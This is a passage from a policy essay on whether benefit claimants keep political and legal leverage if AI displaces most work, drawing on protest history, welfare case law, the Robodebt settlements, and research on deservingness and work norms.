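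A later rule made the threat more formal. According to El Heraldo's *Empezó a regir la norma que habilita a dejar sin planes sociales*, the ministry could remove people from two programmes for blocking roads, interrupting traffic or disturbing public order, or for spending money abroad. The government meanwhile froze the main work benefit at 78,000 pesos a month, and prices nearly tripled by the end of 2025.

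Road blockades became much rarer after Milei took office. The threat to benefits probably contributed to the decline, but so did the police, and the organizations lost their role in the programmes at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

Pensioners kept gathering outside Congress on Wednesdays. Opposition deputies Zaracho, Penacca and colleagues (2025) accused federal forces of violently repressing peaceful demonstrations, many led by pensioners. A court annulled the protocol in late December 2025, El Cronista reported, but the government insisted that it still applied, according to Del Sur Diario's *El Gobierno no baja los brazos y va con todo*. Three more opposition deputies, Ianni, Grabois and Palladino (2026), were still complaining about large security operations around Congress on Wednesdays.

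### Disabled people's campaigns

Disabled Americans won one of their most important victories by occupying an office. A 1973 law banned discrimination against disabled people in any programme that received federal money, but officials delayed the regulations needed to enforce it. In April 1977 protesters occupied offices of the federal health department in several cities. In Washington, officials refused to let in food, and the occupation ended after about a day. In San Francisco, more than 100 people stayed for over three weeks. The Black Panthers brought them hot meals, the mayor sent mattresses, and the machinists' union helped a delegation that travelled to Washington. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, signed the regulations on 28 April with few changes.

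The occupation did not stop anything the country urgently needed. It worked largely because no politician wanted television pictures of police dragging people out of their wheelchairs. The protesters were also asking the government to enforce a law Congress had already passed, and hospitals, universities and local governments would pay much of the cost.

In 2025, Labour MPs stopped their government from tightening the rules for Personal Independence Payment, the main British disability benefit, which helps with the extra costs of disability. The government's own assessment suggested that those affected would lose an average of £4,500 a year. Disabled people demonstrated and wrote to their MPs, but campaigners staged no blockades. Labour had a majority of about 165, so the government would lose if 83 of its MPs voted with the opposition, and more than 120 signed an amendment to stop the bill.

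Ministers first offered to protect existing recipients. On 1 July, less than two hours before the vote, they dropped the new rules for everyone, pending a review due to report in autumn 2026. The rest of the bill passed by 335 votes to 260. It cut the health-related Universal Credit payment for most new claimants from £97 to £50 a week from April 2026. Most of the remaining cut therefore fell on people who were not yet claiming and had little reason to join the campaign.

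Argentina's Congress was also more willing to defend disabled people than pensioners. In 2025 Milei vetoed a pension increase and a law giving more money to disability services. Congress let the pension veto stand but overrode the disability veto in September. The government then delayed applying the law, saying that Congress had not provided the money.

### What automation would take away

Protesters could still block an automated economy's infrastructure, such as the roads that driverless lorries use and the power lines that supply data centres. But companies can move computing work to another data centre far more easily than Argentina could move its highway. Benefit offices would also be harder to disrupt, because software can process a thousand requests almost as easily as one. The NWRO's members could bring an office to a halt because each request took up a caseworker's time. Mass claiming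 would still cost the government money, as Piven and Cloward intended in 1966, unless the government changed the rules as quickly as New York did.

Machines would not turn back from a crowd as the judge and her troops did at Cutral Có, but politicians might still avoid violence because they fear its consequences. When Argentine police killed two road-blockers in June 2002, the outcry led President Eduardo Duhalde to bring elections forward. A president who ordered drones to fire on a crowd could face the same outcry, as long as elections still decided who governed.

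Automation would make it easier to punish protesters without force. Under Milei's policy, somebody had to identify each road-blocker and match that person to a benefit record. Cameras linked to a payment system could do this for a whole crowd within hours. A stopped payment is also less likely than a beating to appear on television, and may go unnoticed by everyone except the person who can no longer buy food. Courts might forbid such penalties, but a protester with no savings can't wait long for a judgment.

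Protesters would also lose allies who can strike, such as the machinists who helped in 1977. The British campaign is more reassuring because it didn't need strikes. It relied on MPs who had to face voters and on a divided governing party, and automation gives politicians no obvious reason to agree more than they do now.

### Unions for people on benefits

In *From Safety Net to Power Base*, a report for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, Keene (2026) proposes giving claimants new ways to act together. Keene, who worked on poverty in the Biden White House, points out that stronger labour laws can't help people who are unable to work. Keene suggests that the federal government create unions of grocery shoppers who receive food aid and unions of patients on Medicaid and Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Keene would also end work requirements and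 let strikers claim unemployment benefit.

These unions could withhold their members' business from companies. Americans have spent more than $90 billion a year in food aid, and a shoppers' union could ask its members to avoid a supermarket chain until the chain lowered its prices. Many Medicaid patients belong to private insurance plans that receive a fee for each member, so a patients' union could threaten to move its members to a competitor. Neither tactic requires members to have jobs. But both put pressure on companies, while Congress decides how much aid there is. The unions could influence Congress only indirectly, perhaps by persuading supermarkets and insurers to lobby against cuts that would leave them with fewer customers.

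Keene's precedents also show how vulnerable such unions would be. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964 required "maximum feasible participation" by poor people in new local programmes. Mayors objected to the federal government funding groups that organized against them, and in 1967 Congress allowed local governments to take the programmes over. Keene also cites ACORN, a network of community groups that grew out of the NWRO and mobilized welfare recipients. It received some public money until 2009, when conservative activists released undercover videos of its staff and Congress voted to cut off its federal funding. ACORN closed the following year.

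## Courts and legal rights to benefits

A single claimant can force a government to act by suing it, even if she has no job and no crowd or majority of voters behind her. But she needs a law that gives her a right to the benefit, someone to argue her case, and a government that obeys the judge.

### Benefits as property

Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, thought that more and more Americans would need such rights. In *The New Property*, Reich (1964) described government as a "gigantic syphon" that draws in money and pays it out as benefits, salaries, contracts and subsidies. American governments spent about $165 billion in 1961, when personal income totalled $416 billion. Reich also counted licences, because they could be worth a great deal. A New York taxi permit that cost $200 a year sold for more than $20,000.

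Courts had often treated benefits such as pensions and licences as gifts, reasoning that the state could attach any conditions it liked to something it didn't have to give. Reich's main example was Ephram Nestor, an immigrant who paid Social Security contributions from 1936 to 1955. He had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when membership was legal. Congress later made past membership grounds for deportation, and took away the pensions of people deported on those grounds. The government deported Nestor in 1956 and soon stopped paying his wife, who had stayed in America. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of benefits by five votes to four, holding that he had no "accrued property right" to his pension. Contributions therefore gave people a weaker legal right to their benefits than Roosevelt's promise had suggested.

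Reich compared conditional government benefits to land under feudalism, which a vassal held on condition of loyalty to his lord. He valued private property because the government must justify interfering with an owner, whereas a person who depends on a benefit must justify keeping it. Robodebt's victims were in the same position as that person when they had to disprove their debts.

Reich rejected the argument that the state may withdraw benefits because the money is its own. He replied that American land also began as grants from kings and Congress, often with conditions such as settling on it. The law still protects a farmer's title because secure ownership is useful to society. He wanted governments to hold fair hearings before taking benefits away, and to stop using payments to pressure people into giving up constitutional rights. He thought payments such as unemployment benefit should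 eventually belong to the recipient, and that a state might owe compensation if it had to revoke one for an overriding public purpose.

Reich also noticed that large companies suffered less from this system than individuals. A taxi driver who broke the rules could lose his licence, while a company with a fleet might lose a driver but would keep its valuable permits. In a footnote, he mentioned a committee that had just called for a guaranteed income because of the "cybernation revolution" (automation by computer).

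### The right to a hearing

In the late 1960s, New York City gave welfare claimants seven days' notice before it stopped their payments. They could send a written statement to a senior official but had no right to meet him. They could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The state was supposed to hold the hearing within ten working days and decide within another twelve, but lawyers conceded in court that officials missed these deadlines.

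Twenty claimants sued. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his benefit for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that officials must hold a hearing before they stop someone's welfare. They must tell the claimant their reasons in advance, let her speak in person and question witnesses against her, and allow her to bring a lawyer, though the state need not pay for one. An impartial official must then base the decision on the evidence and give reasons for it. Justice William Brennan, who wrote the opinion, cited the legal scholar Charles Reich and suggested that welfare might be more like property than a gift.

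The majority based this right on need. A contractor whom the government has blacklisted can usually support himself while he challenges the decision. A claimant may have nothing to live on while she waits, and having to look for food makes it harder for her to challenge the decision. The majority therefore gave people with almost no economic power a stronger right than the government's own business partners had. They accepted that this would be expensive, and that the state would probably never recover money it paid to ineligible people before their hearings. Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, thought that his colleagues were imposing their own idea of fairness and that nobody could predict how they would weigh the same interests in a later case.

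### What a hearing could not change

Two weeks later, the same U.S. Supreme Court justices decided *Dandridge v. Williams*. Maryland paid no family more than $250 a month in welfare, however many children it had. By the state's calculation, Linda Williams needed $296.15 for herself and her eight children. A hearing could not have helped her, because officials had applied the rule correctly.

The Supreme Court upheld the limit. The majority required only that it have a "reasonable basis", and found one in encouraging work and keeping some balance between families on welfare and families on low wages. This reasoning is close to the old principle of less eligibility. The majority accepted it even though apparently nobody in the families who sued could work. They added that the difficult problems of public welfare "are not the business of this Court".

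After *Goldberg*, claimants had a right to fair procedure, but legislators could still set the amount of benefits or end the programme. Congress ended the family welfare programme in 1996. The law that replaced it, now in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, does not "entitle any individual or family to assistance". *Goldberg* had protected benefits that people were entitled to by statute, so Congress could weaken that protection by removing the entitlement, without amending the Constitution. State laws may still create their own entitlements.

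The legal scholar David Super argues in *Offering an Invisible Hand* (2004) that lawyers lost their central role in American welfare at about this time. He points to the 1996 law and to limits Congress had placed on federally funded legal aid the year before. States then relied more on procedures that discouraged people from claiming, which made a family's failure to get help look like its own choice. In the two years after a recession began in July 1990, the number of families on cash welfare rose by 11% and then 7%. After the recession of March 2001, it fell by about 2% a year, while the number of people receiving food stamps rose by 11% and then 9%.

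Super acknowledges that families may have freely chosen not to claim. But if he is right about the procedures, *Goldberg* offers little protection against them, because a mother who gives up halfway through an application has no benefit to defend. In a later article, *A New New Property* (2013), Super concludes that procedural rights have been "largely ineffectual", especially for people on low incomes.

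### Germany's guaranteed minimum

German judges have gone further and recognized a right to the benefit itself. In 2010 they ruled on three cases about the basic benefit then known as Hartz IV, which paid a single adult €345 a month and a child under 14 €207, according to JURIST's *Germany court rules welfare law unconstitutional* (2010).

Article 1 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable, and Article 20 makes Germany a social state. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010*, the Federal Constitutional Court held that these articles together guarantee a minimum livelihood to everyone in need. It must cover what a person needs to survive and to take some part in social, cultural and political life. A claimant is therefore entitled to more than food and shelter, and should also be able to afford, for example, the bus fare to a public meeting.

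The judges did not say how much money this required, but they objected to how parliament had arrived at the rates. For instance, it had set the younger children's rate at 60% of an adult's without working out what children need. The judges gave parliament until the end of the year to calculate the rates properly, and left the old ones in force until then. Parliament could still have chosen a fairly low figure if it calculated carefully.

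Two years later, the Federal Constitutional Court was stricter about payments to asylum seekers, which had not changed since 1993. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 18 July 2012*, it called these payments "evidently insufficient" and described the minimum as a human right, so people do not need German citizenship to claim it. If a German government revoked a family's citizenship, as Kuwait's government does, it would still owe the family a minimum while they lived in Germany.

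Sanctions are harder to reconcile with such a right, because any cut to a benefit that only just covers a person's needs leaves her with less than she needs. In 2019 the Constitutional Court limited the cuts that benefit offices could impose. Politicians moved to tighten basic support again in 2025 and 2026. Any rules that stop a person's payment altogether are the most likely to test the court's limits.

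A government could defend such a rule by arguing that a man who refuses a suitable job is not in need, because he could support himself. This is plausible if the job exists and he can do it, but much less so if he has missed appointments because he is depressed. In an economy with almost no jobs to refuse, the argument would fail for nearly everyone.

### The Robodebt lawsuits

The Australians who sued over Robodebt could argue that existing benefits law did not let the government prove a debt by averaging someone's income, so they did not need a constitutional right.

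Centrelink had spread Deanna Amato's half-year of wages over a full year. She sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service. The government conceded in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared that her debt had no valid basis. The department had begun sending letters in large numbers more than three years earlier.

Amato's case dealt only with her own debt. Gordon Legal, a private law firm, ran a class action, in which many people with similar claims sue together. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that the government had twice pursued the lead claimant, Katherine Prygodicz, for more than $14,000. Most people lost less than she did. The average refund was about $2,000, so many victims could have spent more on a lawyer by suing alone than they stood to recover.

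The two sides agreed to settle in 2020, and the Federal Court approved the settlement the following year. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) values it at more than $1.8 billion. Most of this was money the government had wrongly collected or debts it stopped claiming. Beyond these refunds and cancelled debts, people received only about $112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Divided equally among the 381,000 people with refunds, this is less than $300 each.

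SBS reports that the royal commission then uncovered information that the first settlement had not taken into account. Gordon Legal appealed in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another $475 million. Up to $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs bring the new settlement to $548.5 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the previous government.

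The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment should be about $3,800. Gordon Legal expects to pay fixed sums between October 2026 and March 2027 and, starting in mid-2028, to pay people who chose an individual assessment. A woman who received a false debt in late 2016 would have waited about six years for her first compensation and would wait ten to twelve years for the rest, which she will get only if she registered by the deadline.

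The scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Lawsuits can therefore make mistreatment expensive even when the victims have no labour or tax to withhold. But the cost came too late to deter the ministers responsible, who had left office by the time of the larger settlement. Voters also helped bring about that settlement by electing a Labor government in 2022, which set up the royal commission and could admit the harm without admitting fault.

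### What courts depend on

Judges have few means of their own to make a government obey. Robodebt continued after the 2017 tribunal ruling against it, and Argentina's ministers stood by their protest rules after a court annulled them.

Governments have some reasons to obey courts that would survive automation. The owners of machines would want courts to enforce their contracts and protect their property, and might worry about a government that ignored judges. Their worry would help claimants only if they thought that a government that disobeyed rulings on benefits would eventually disobey rulings on property. A government could reassure them by obeying courts in commercial cases, even if it disobeyed them in all others.

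Claimants also depend on lawyers they can't pay. The lawyers in *Goldberg* came from the Center on Social Welfare Policy and Law and from Mobilization for Youth Legal Services, according to Legal Aid History's *Goldberg v. Kelly (1970)*. Governments often fund such services and can restrict them, as Congress did in 1995. Private firms can take some of the remaining cases if a large settlement might cover their costs, but they have less reason to represent a claimant who wants only a fair hearing. AI might make legal help much cheaper, but it would not give claimants rights that aren't in the law.

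Legislators can take many of these rights away. Australia's parliament could have changed the benefits law that Amato relied on. In Alaska, where residents receive a yearly dividend from oil wealth, the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the payment depends on the legislature's annual budget. The German right is harder to remove, because the Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Politicians who wanted to weaken it could more easily appoint judges who interpret those principles narrowly.

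### Rulings for people without leverage

Even so, courts have often ruled for people with no economic leverage. In 1963 the US Supreme Court held that South Carolina could not refuse unemployment benefits to a Seventh-day Adventist because she would not work on Saturdays. In 1968 it rejected an Alabama rule that denied aid to children whose mother was living with an able-bodied man. *The Changing Face of Welfare* describes a 1969 case in which the Court stopped states from making newcomers wait a year for welfare. Germany's asylum seekers had even less power than these claimants because they could not vote.

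The courts protected these claimants even though the government did not need them. One reason is that judges have to explain their decisions, and they find it hard to justify treating a claimant worse than a taxpayer in a similar position. When Brennan rejected the idea that welfare was a mere privilege, he drew partly on earlier cases about a tax exemption, a public job, an accountant's right to represent clients before a tax board, and a shopkeeper's right to a liquor licence.

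Welfare claimants benefited from precedents set by people who went to court to defend their businesses and careers. Those precedents would still exist in an automated economy, but fewer people would have a career to lose or the money to fight for it, so claimants would have to win more of the new precedents themselves.

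## Who is thought to deserve support when most people do not work

Judges mostly leave the level of benefits to elected politicians, who have to consider whom voters want to help. Deservingness is the public's judgment of whether a person in need ought to get help. For people of working age, this judgment depends heavily on the work norm, the shared expectation that able adults should support themselves by working. If AI took most jobs, voters would have to drop this expectation, replace it, or think badly of most of the population.

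### Five criteria

The sociologist van Oorschot (2000), in *Who should get what, and why?*, set out five criteria people use to judge someone in need: whether she could have avoided the need (control), whether she is grateful and compliant (attitude), whether she has given or will give something in return (reciprocity), whether she is like them (identity), and how badly off she is (need). Laenen and Roosma, in *Who should get what and why?*, write that the public scores whole groups on these criteria. The table gives possible scores for three people.

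| Criterion | Pensioner | Unemployed person | Worker replaced by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nobody can avoid ageing | Voters may blame her if there are vacancies | Voters can hardly blame her, unless her colleagues found new jobs |
| Attitude | Voters rarely question it | She has to show that she wants work | She may be angry rather than grateful |
| Reciprocity | Strong, after decades of work | Depends on her work record | Strong if she had a long career |
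| Identity | A parent, or the voter's own future | Weaker, especially if she belongs to a minority | Strong if voters fear for their own jobs |
| Need | Varies, since many own homes | Usually high | High once her savings run out |

These scores match what Europeans say in surveys. A comparison of European countries by van Oorschot (2016), first published ten years earlier, found that people in every country ranked the elderly as most deserving of support, closely followed by the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and immigrants last.

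A translator who loses her job to software at 50 seems nearly as deserving as a pensioner, because she did nothing wrong and has paid tax for 25 years. Her daughter, who is 20 and has never found a job, can't be blamed either, but she has contributed nothing yet and may never get the chance. The first people to lose their jobs to AI would therefore have a stronger claim on public sympathy than the generation after them. People who had never worked would likewise lack the claim that today's pensioners have earned.

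### "Lazy" and "unlucky"

People judge who deserves welfare quickly and on little information. Petersen, Slothuus and colleagues (2010), in *Deservingness versus values in public opinion on welfare*, call this mental shortcut the "deservingness heuristic". They ran two experiments within national surveys in Denmark and found that people used the shortcut automatically, whether or not they knew much about politics. When the description of a claimant contained clear cues about deservingness, people's general political values stopped affecting their answers.

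Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen then compared Denmark with the United States, where welfare is much less generous. They describe the experiment in LSE's *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (2014). About 1,000 people in each country read about a man on welfare and said whether the state should tighten the eligibility rules for people like him. One group learned nothing else about him. A second read that he was fit and healthy but had never had a regular job and was not motivated to get one. A third read that he had always worked until he was injured on the job, and was very motivated to return.

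When given no details about a claimant, Americans favoured tighter welfare rules more than Danes did. The difference almost disappeared when the claimant was described as either a man who didn't want a job or one who was injured. Both nationalities were unsympathetic to the man who didn't want a job and sympathetic to the injured one. So Danes and Americans seem to judge an individual in much the same way, but imagine different people when they hear the word "welfare".

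The "unlucky" man had a work record and the right attitude as well as bad luck, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered most. This makes its results hard to apply to AI, because the three would no longer go together in a fully automated economy. Most young adults would be fit, would never have had a regular job and would have little motivation to look for one, which matches the description of the lazy man almost word for word.

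Denmark had a public argument about two real claimants, whom the press called "Poor Carina" and "Lazy Robert". Robert had said openly that he preferred welfare to a low-paid job. Afterwards, about four in ten Danes changed their minds about social assistance, and most of them became less supportive. Aarøe told Aarhus University that the labels politicians choose for people on welfare can easily have a big impact on public attitudes. This suggests that the generosity of a country like Denmark can depend on which claimants are in the news.

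Americans often imagine welfare claimants as Black. Martin Gilens argued in *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999) that most Americans support spending on health, education and old people, and even on the poor, but oppose "welfare" because they associate it with Black people they believe to be lazy. He found that 62% of the poor people pictured in the main American news magazines between 1988 and 1992 were Black, compared with 29% of poor Americans. White Americans who thought Black people were lazy were especially likely to oppose welfare.

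If Gilens is right, public support for people without work will depend partly on who loses their jobs first. White office workers would not fit the stereotype, and the public might treat a payment for them as insurance rather than welfare. But Americans already distinguish Social Security from family welfare in this way, and a government could preserve the distinction by giving displaced professionals a separate, more generous scheme.

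### When claiming becomes common

Claimants judge themselves too. Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999), in *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State*, assume that people are ashamed to live on benefits, and that they feel less shame when many others do the same. An earlier version of the model, Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1996), in *Social Norms, the Welfare State, and Voting*, gives the condition under which a person works as

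*u*((1 − *t*)*w*) > *u*(*T*) + *α* − *v*(*x*)

Here *w* is her wage, *t* the tax rate, *T* the benefit and *α* the value of the free time she would gain by not working. The share of the population on benefits is *x*, and *v*(*x*) is the shame of claiming them, which falls as *x* rises. The function *u* turns income into satisfaction.

This can produce two very different societies. Suppose the benefit is $400 a week and the extra free time is worth $250. Claiming is then worth $650 a week minus the shame, also counted in dollars, and a job is worth taking only if it pays more than that after tax.

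| Share already claiming | Shame | Pay that makes a job worthwhile | Share who can't earn that much | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $350 | $300 | 10% | Claiming stays at 10% |
| 25% | $300 | $350 | 15% | Claiming falls |
| 40% | $200 | $450 | 40% | Claiming stays at 40% unless something disturbs it |
| 55% | $100 | $550 | 65% | Claiming rises |
| 70% | $50 | $600 | 70% | Claiming stays at 70% |

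With the same people, wages and benefit, the share of people claiming can therefore settle at 10% or at 70%. Someone who could earn $400 takes the job when the share is 10% because claiming would embarrass her, but claims when it is 70% because nearly everybody she knows does. The 40% row is a tipping point, where a few extra claimants reduce the shame, which draws in more people until claiming reaches 70%.

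The high-claiming society would cost more. Among 100 adults, paying 10 claimants costs $4,000 a week, or about $44 per worker. Paying 70 costs $28,000, or about $933 for each of the 30 who still work. Lindbeck and colleagues show that for any given combination of tax and benefit, the budget can balance at no more than one share of claimants. A government that taxes wages would have to change the tax or the benefit long before claiming reached 70%. If machines supplied the revenue, it might not have to, so the high-claiming society could last.

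A society could lose its shame about claiming benefits and still pay claimants very little. *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 2002) models how this could happen when people vote on the benefit and the norm against claiming takes time to adjust. One example starts with about 21% of people on benefits worth 63% of the wage. The risk of unemployment then rises by three percentage points. If shame adjusted immediately, voters would take this into account and cut the benefit to 48% of the wage. If it lags, they choose a more generous benefit because the norm still looks strong. More people then claim, the norm weakens, and the process repeats at each election until 43% of people are on a benefit worth only 20% of the wage. Lindbeck and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast what would happen in any country.

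Some evidence supports the model's assumption about how claiming spreads. Marianne Bertrand, Erzo Luttmer and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2000 that people in the United States were more likely to be on welfare if they lived among many speakers of their language and their language group used welfare heavily. But neighbours also tell each other how to apply, so shame may not be the reason.

The model is least useful for full automation because it assumes that people can choose to work. In the 2002 version, people without work feel shame only if they haven't looked for a job. If no search ever succeeded, everyone would receive the same benefit, but those who looked would avoid the shame. As long as any shame remained, the whole population would keep applying for jobs that didn't exist. Lindbeck and colleagues never considered this case because they assumed that some searches succeed and that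 searching takes no effort or money. There is already a partial precedent in the American food aid rules of 2025, which apply work requirements in places with too few jobs.

### When joblessness spreads

If people blame the unemployed less when jobs are scarce, mass unemployment should make voters kinder. Van Oorschot's comparison of European countries supports this. People attached fewer conditions to their solidarity in countries with higher unemployment, and more in countries that were poorer or where people trusted each other and the state less. The type of welfare system and its level of spending made no difference. A country that automated successfully would be rich and have high unemployment, both of which should make its citizens more lenient. But van Oorschot compared countries at one point in time and did not follow any of them through a rise in unemployment.

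Britain's experience over time is less encouraging. In the slump of the early 1990s, roughly a quarter of people told the British Social Attitudes survey that unemployment benefits were too high and discouraged work. In 2011, when unemployment was high again, about 60% said so. Politicians of both main parties had promised for much of the time in between to be tough on claimants, which may have affected opinion more than the number of vacancies did.

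A recession leaves most people in work, so it can't show what happens when nearly everyone loses their job. The Austrian village of Marienthal came closer to that after its textile mill closed around 1930. About three-quarters of its families were living on unemployment relief when Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied it. People could lose their relief for earning a little money on the side, and some villagers anonymously reported neighbours to the authorities for doing so, despite being in the same position themselves. However, relief in Marienthal was meagre and temporary, and its rules were set in a country where most people still had jobs.

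### Workers replaced by machines

There are good reasons to expect sympathy for people who lose their jobs to AI. *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology* notes that the public generally supports government help for workers it considers less responsible for their unemployment. The OECD's 2024 Risks that Matter survey found growing fear of AI automation in many countries and broad support for protecting workers from it.

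Experiments suggest that people have no special sympathy for workers who lose their jobs to automation. *Automation versus openness* describes two experiments in Spain in which people read about invented workers, some replaced by machines and others by foreign workers. People did not think those replaced by machines deserved benefits more than the others did, and the threat of automation did not increase demand for redistribution any more than the threat of foreign competition did. Both groups of workers were blameless, so people may sympathize with workers replaced by machines only as much as they do with anyone who loses a job for reasons outside their control.

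Graduates hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI, and they could get less sympathy than other workers if they lose them. Diessner, Hope and colleagues (2026) asked 3,916 Americans to judge invented people whose characteristics varied at random. Respondents were less willing to give state help to people with a university education than to people without one. They may have assumed that graduates have savings or can easily find another job. If so, their attitudes could change once it became clear that a degree no longer helped, though perhaps not before the first graduates to lose their jobs had spent their savings.

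Public sympathy doesn't guarantee that help arrives. The United States has had Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, since the 1960s. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that it failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. A similar programme for AI would have to decide whose job AI had taken. This might be clear for a translator dismissed the same week her employer bought software, but it would be much harder to establish for a graduate who can't find a first job because firms have stopped hiring beginners.

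### Does the work norm fade?

The most optimistic forecast is that people will stop expecting each other to work once machines do it better. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), the economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs argue that people should stop expecting this. They ask how a government that cared equally about everyone's welfare would distribute work and income. In their model, a person should work only if what she produces is worth more to society than the free time she gives up.

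Suppose an hour of free time is worth $15 to everyone. If a cleaner produces $20 an hour and an engineer $80, both should work. If machines halve the value of what each produces, the cleaner should stop, because she now produces only $10 an hour, while the engineer, at $40, should continue. Everyone receives the same income, so the cleaner is better off than the engineer because she has more free time. Work requirements in today's benefit systems do the opposite, pressing the lowest earners to take jobs.

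Some people would keep working because they enjoy it. Korinek and Juelfs think they should be free to, even if their work is worth nothing to anyone else. But they cite a Gallup survey which found that nearly 85% of the world's employees were not engaged in their work, and suggest that many of these employees would happily stop working in exchange for an income below their current wage.

Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that losing a job usually makes people unhappy and can harm their health, their families and their children's education. But retirement tends to make people happier. They attribute this partly to the belief that retired people have earned their rest, and partly to the customs and institutions that support them. They suggest that governments should describe the end of work as humanity's retirement after a job well done. For generations, parents have taught their children to value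 hard work, so Korinek and Juelfs think it may take a new generation to accept this idea fully.

Parents may also stop teaching their children that they ought to work. Lindbeck and Nyberg argue in *Raising Children to Work Hard* that parents teach this norm partly to avoid having to support their children as adults. Parents can't credibly threaten to let an idle son go hungry, so they make him feel guilty about idleness while he is young. Generous state insurance gives them less reason to do so, and Lindbeck and Nyberg found some evidence that they do it less. If no amount of effort could get a child a job, parents would have even less reason. The norm would then fade over decades, so the first people to lose their jobs would still feel ashamed.

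The retirement story is weaker for 20-year-olds who have never worked, because they would have to claim credit for the work of earlier generations. Voters accept something like this for inherited wealth, but they have not usually accepted it for welfare.

### New duties in place of jobs

People may instead still expect recipients to give something in return, but stop insisting that it be a job. Korinek and Juelfs note that many proposals for a basic income after automation, including those of Kai-Fu Lee and Daniel Susskind, would require recipients to contribute to society, for example through public works. The new Medicaid rule already accepts study and community service in place of a job, and Gulf states give citizens government jobs that may involve little work.

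Korinek and Juelfs object to requiring socially beneficial activities in return for income, because people disagree widely about which activities benefit society and some would impose their choices on others. They would support such a requirement only if the activity brought benefits that people ignored when making their own decisions, and if there was no better way to get those benefits. Social contact may be one such benefit, but a town could encourage it by opening a sports club, without making anyone's income depend on joining.

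Officials would also have to check whether people met the conditions. A woman caring for her disabled father might have to prove how many hours she spent with him, and a student might lose his income by failing an exam. These conditions would sound kinder than a requirement to look for work, but officials would have the same power to stop payments as they have now. They might use it more often, because it is harder to check whether someone was a good citizen than whether he turned up for work.

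### A working minority

Jobs are unlikely to disappear all at once. If a fifth of adults still had jobs, the work norm might survive among them, and they might look down on everyone else. They would also have more economic leverage than the rest. Korinek and Juelfs's plan could make the resentment worse, because the engineer in the example works for the same income as the cleaner who stays at home. Paying her more would give her a reason to accept the arrangement, but it would also give her a higher status to defend.

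Her complaint would be stronger if her taxes paid for the cleaner's income. If machines produced nearly all the revenue, she could no longer say she was supporting anyone, though the owners of the machines could. They might see themselves as the only people still contributing, even if they had inherited their shares and never worked.

### How deep reciprocity goes

The main argument against expecting the norm to fade is that its origins predate paid employment. In their LSE article, Aarøe and Petersen trace modern attitudes towards welfare to social instincts. On this view, people evolved in small groups where sharing food protected everyone against bad luck only if they stopped helping those who took food and never gave any. Voters reading about a lazy stranger therefore react as their ancestors would have to a lazy neighbour. The close agreement between Danes and Americans fits this explanation,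 although evidence from two rich Western countries can't establish that the reaction is universal.

Concern for reciprocity can also overcome other prejudices. In experiments in Slovakia, members of the ethnic majority supported policies to help the Roma, a minority that faces severe discrimination, when benefits depended on making a contribution. This suggests that conditions can win support for helping unpopular groups, which would tempt politicians to attach conditions to any new payment.

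Even if the instinct is permanent, it need not apply to paid work. Nobody calls a four-year-old lazy for not having a job, because nobody thinks she could do one. People could come to see adults the same way if machines did everything better and everyone knew it. But voters would probably still notice who looked after their parents, helped their neighbours or spent all day drinking. The evidence therefore better supports a change in what people expect of each other than an end to those expectations. The harshness of the new expectations would depend partly on who was still in a position to judge, and on whether they could enforce their judgment by stopping someone's income.

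## What changes when claimants are the majority

Step 4 of the argument is that AI may leave most citizens without economic leverage. At the end of 2026, employment figures from rich countries showed nothing close to that. Companies were hiring fewer young people for some kinds of office work, and researchers disagreed about how much AI contributed to the decline.

### Jobs in late 2026

American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, and new claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). These figures overstate how easy it was to find work, because retirements and the immigration crackdown had shrunk the workforce, and employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. But construction firms added 95,000 jobs between January and October, partly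 because they were building data centres for AI, as Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports.

The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, based on surveys in 14 countries, found no widespread displacement either. Among employers that use AI, 11% had cut staff in the previous year and 39% had added staff, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*. Only 9% of those that cut staff called AI the main reason, or about 1% of all employers using AI.

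The clearest losses are among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with other occupations. Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the rest, so about half of the gap comes from missing growth and the rest from a fall in employment (The Indian Express, *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, 2026).

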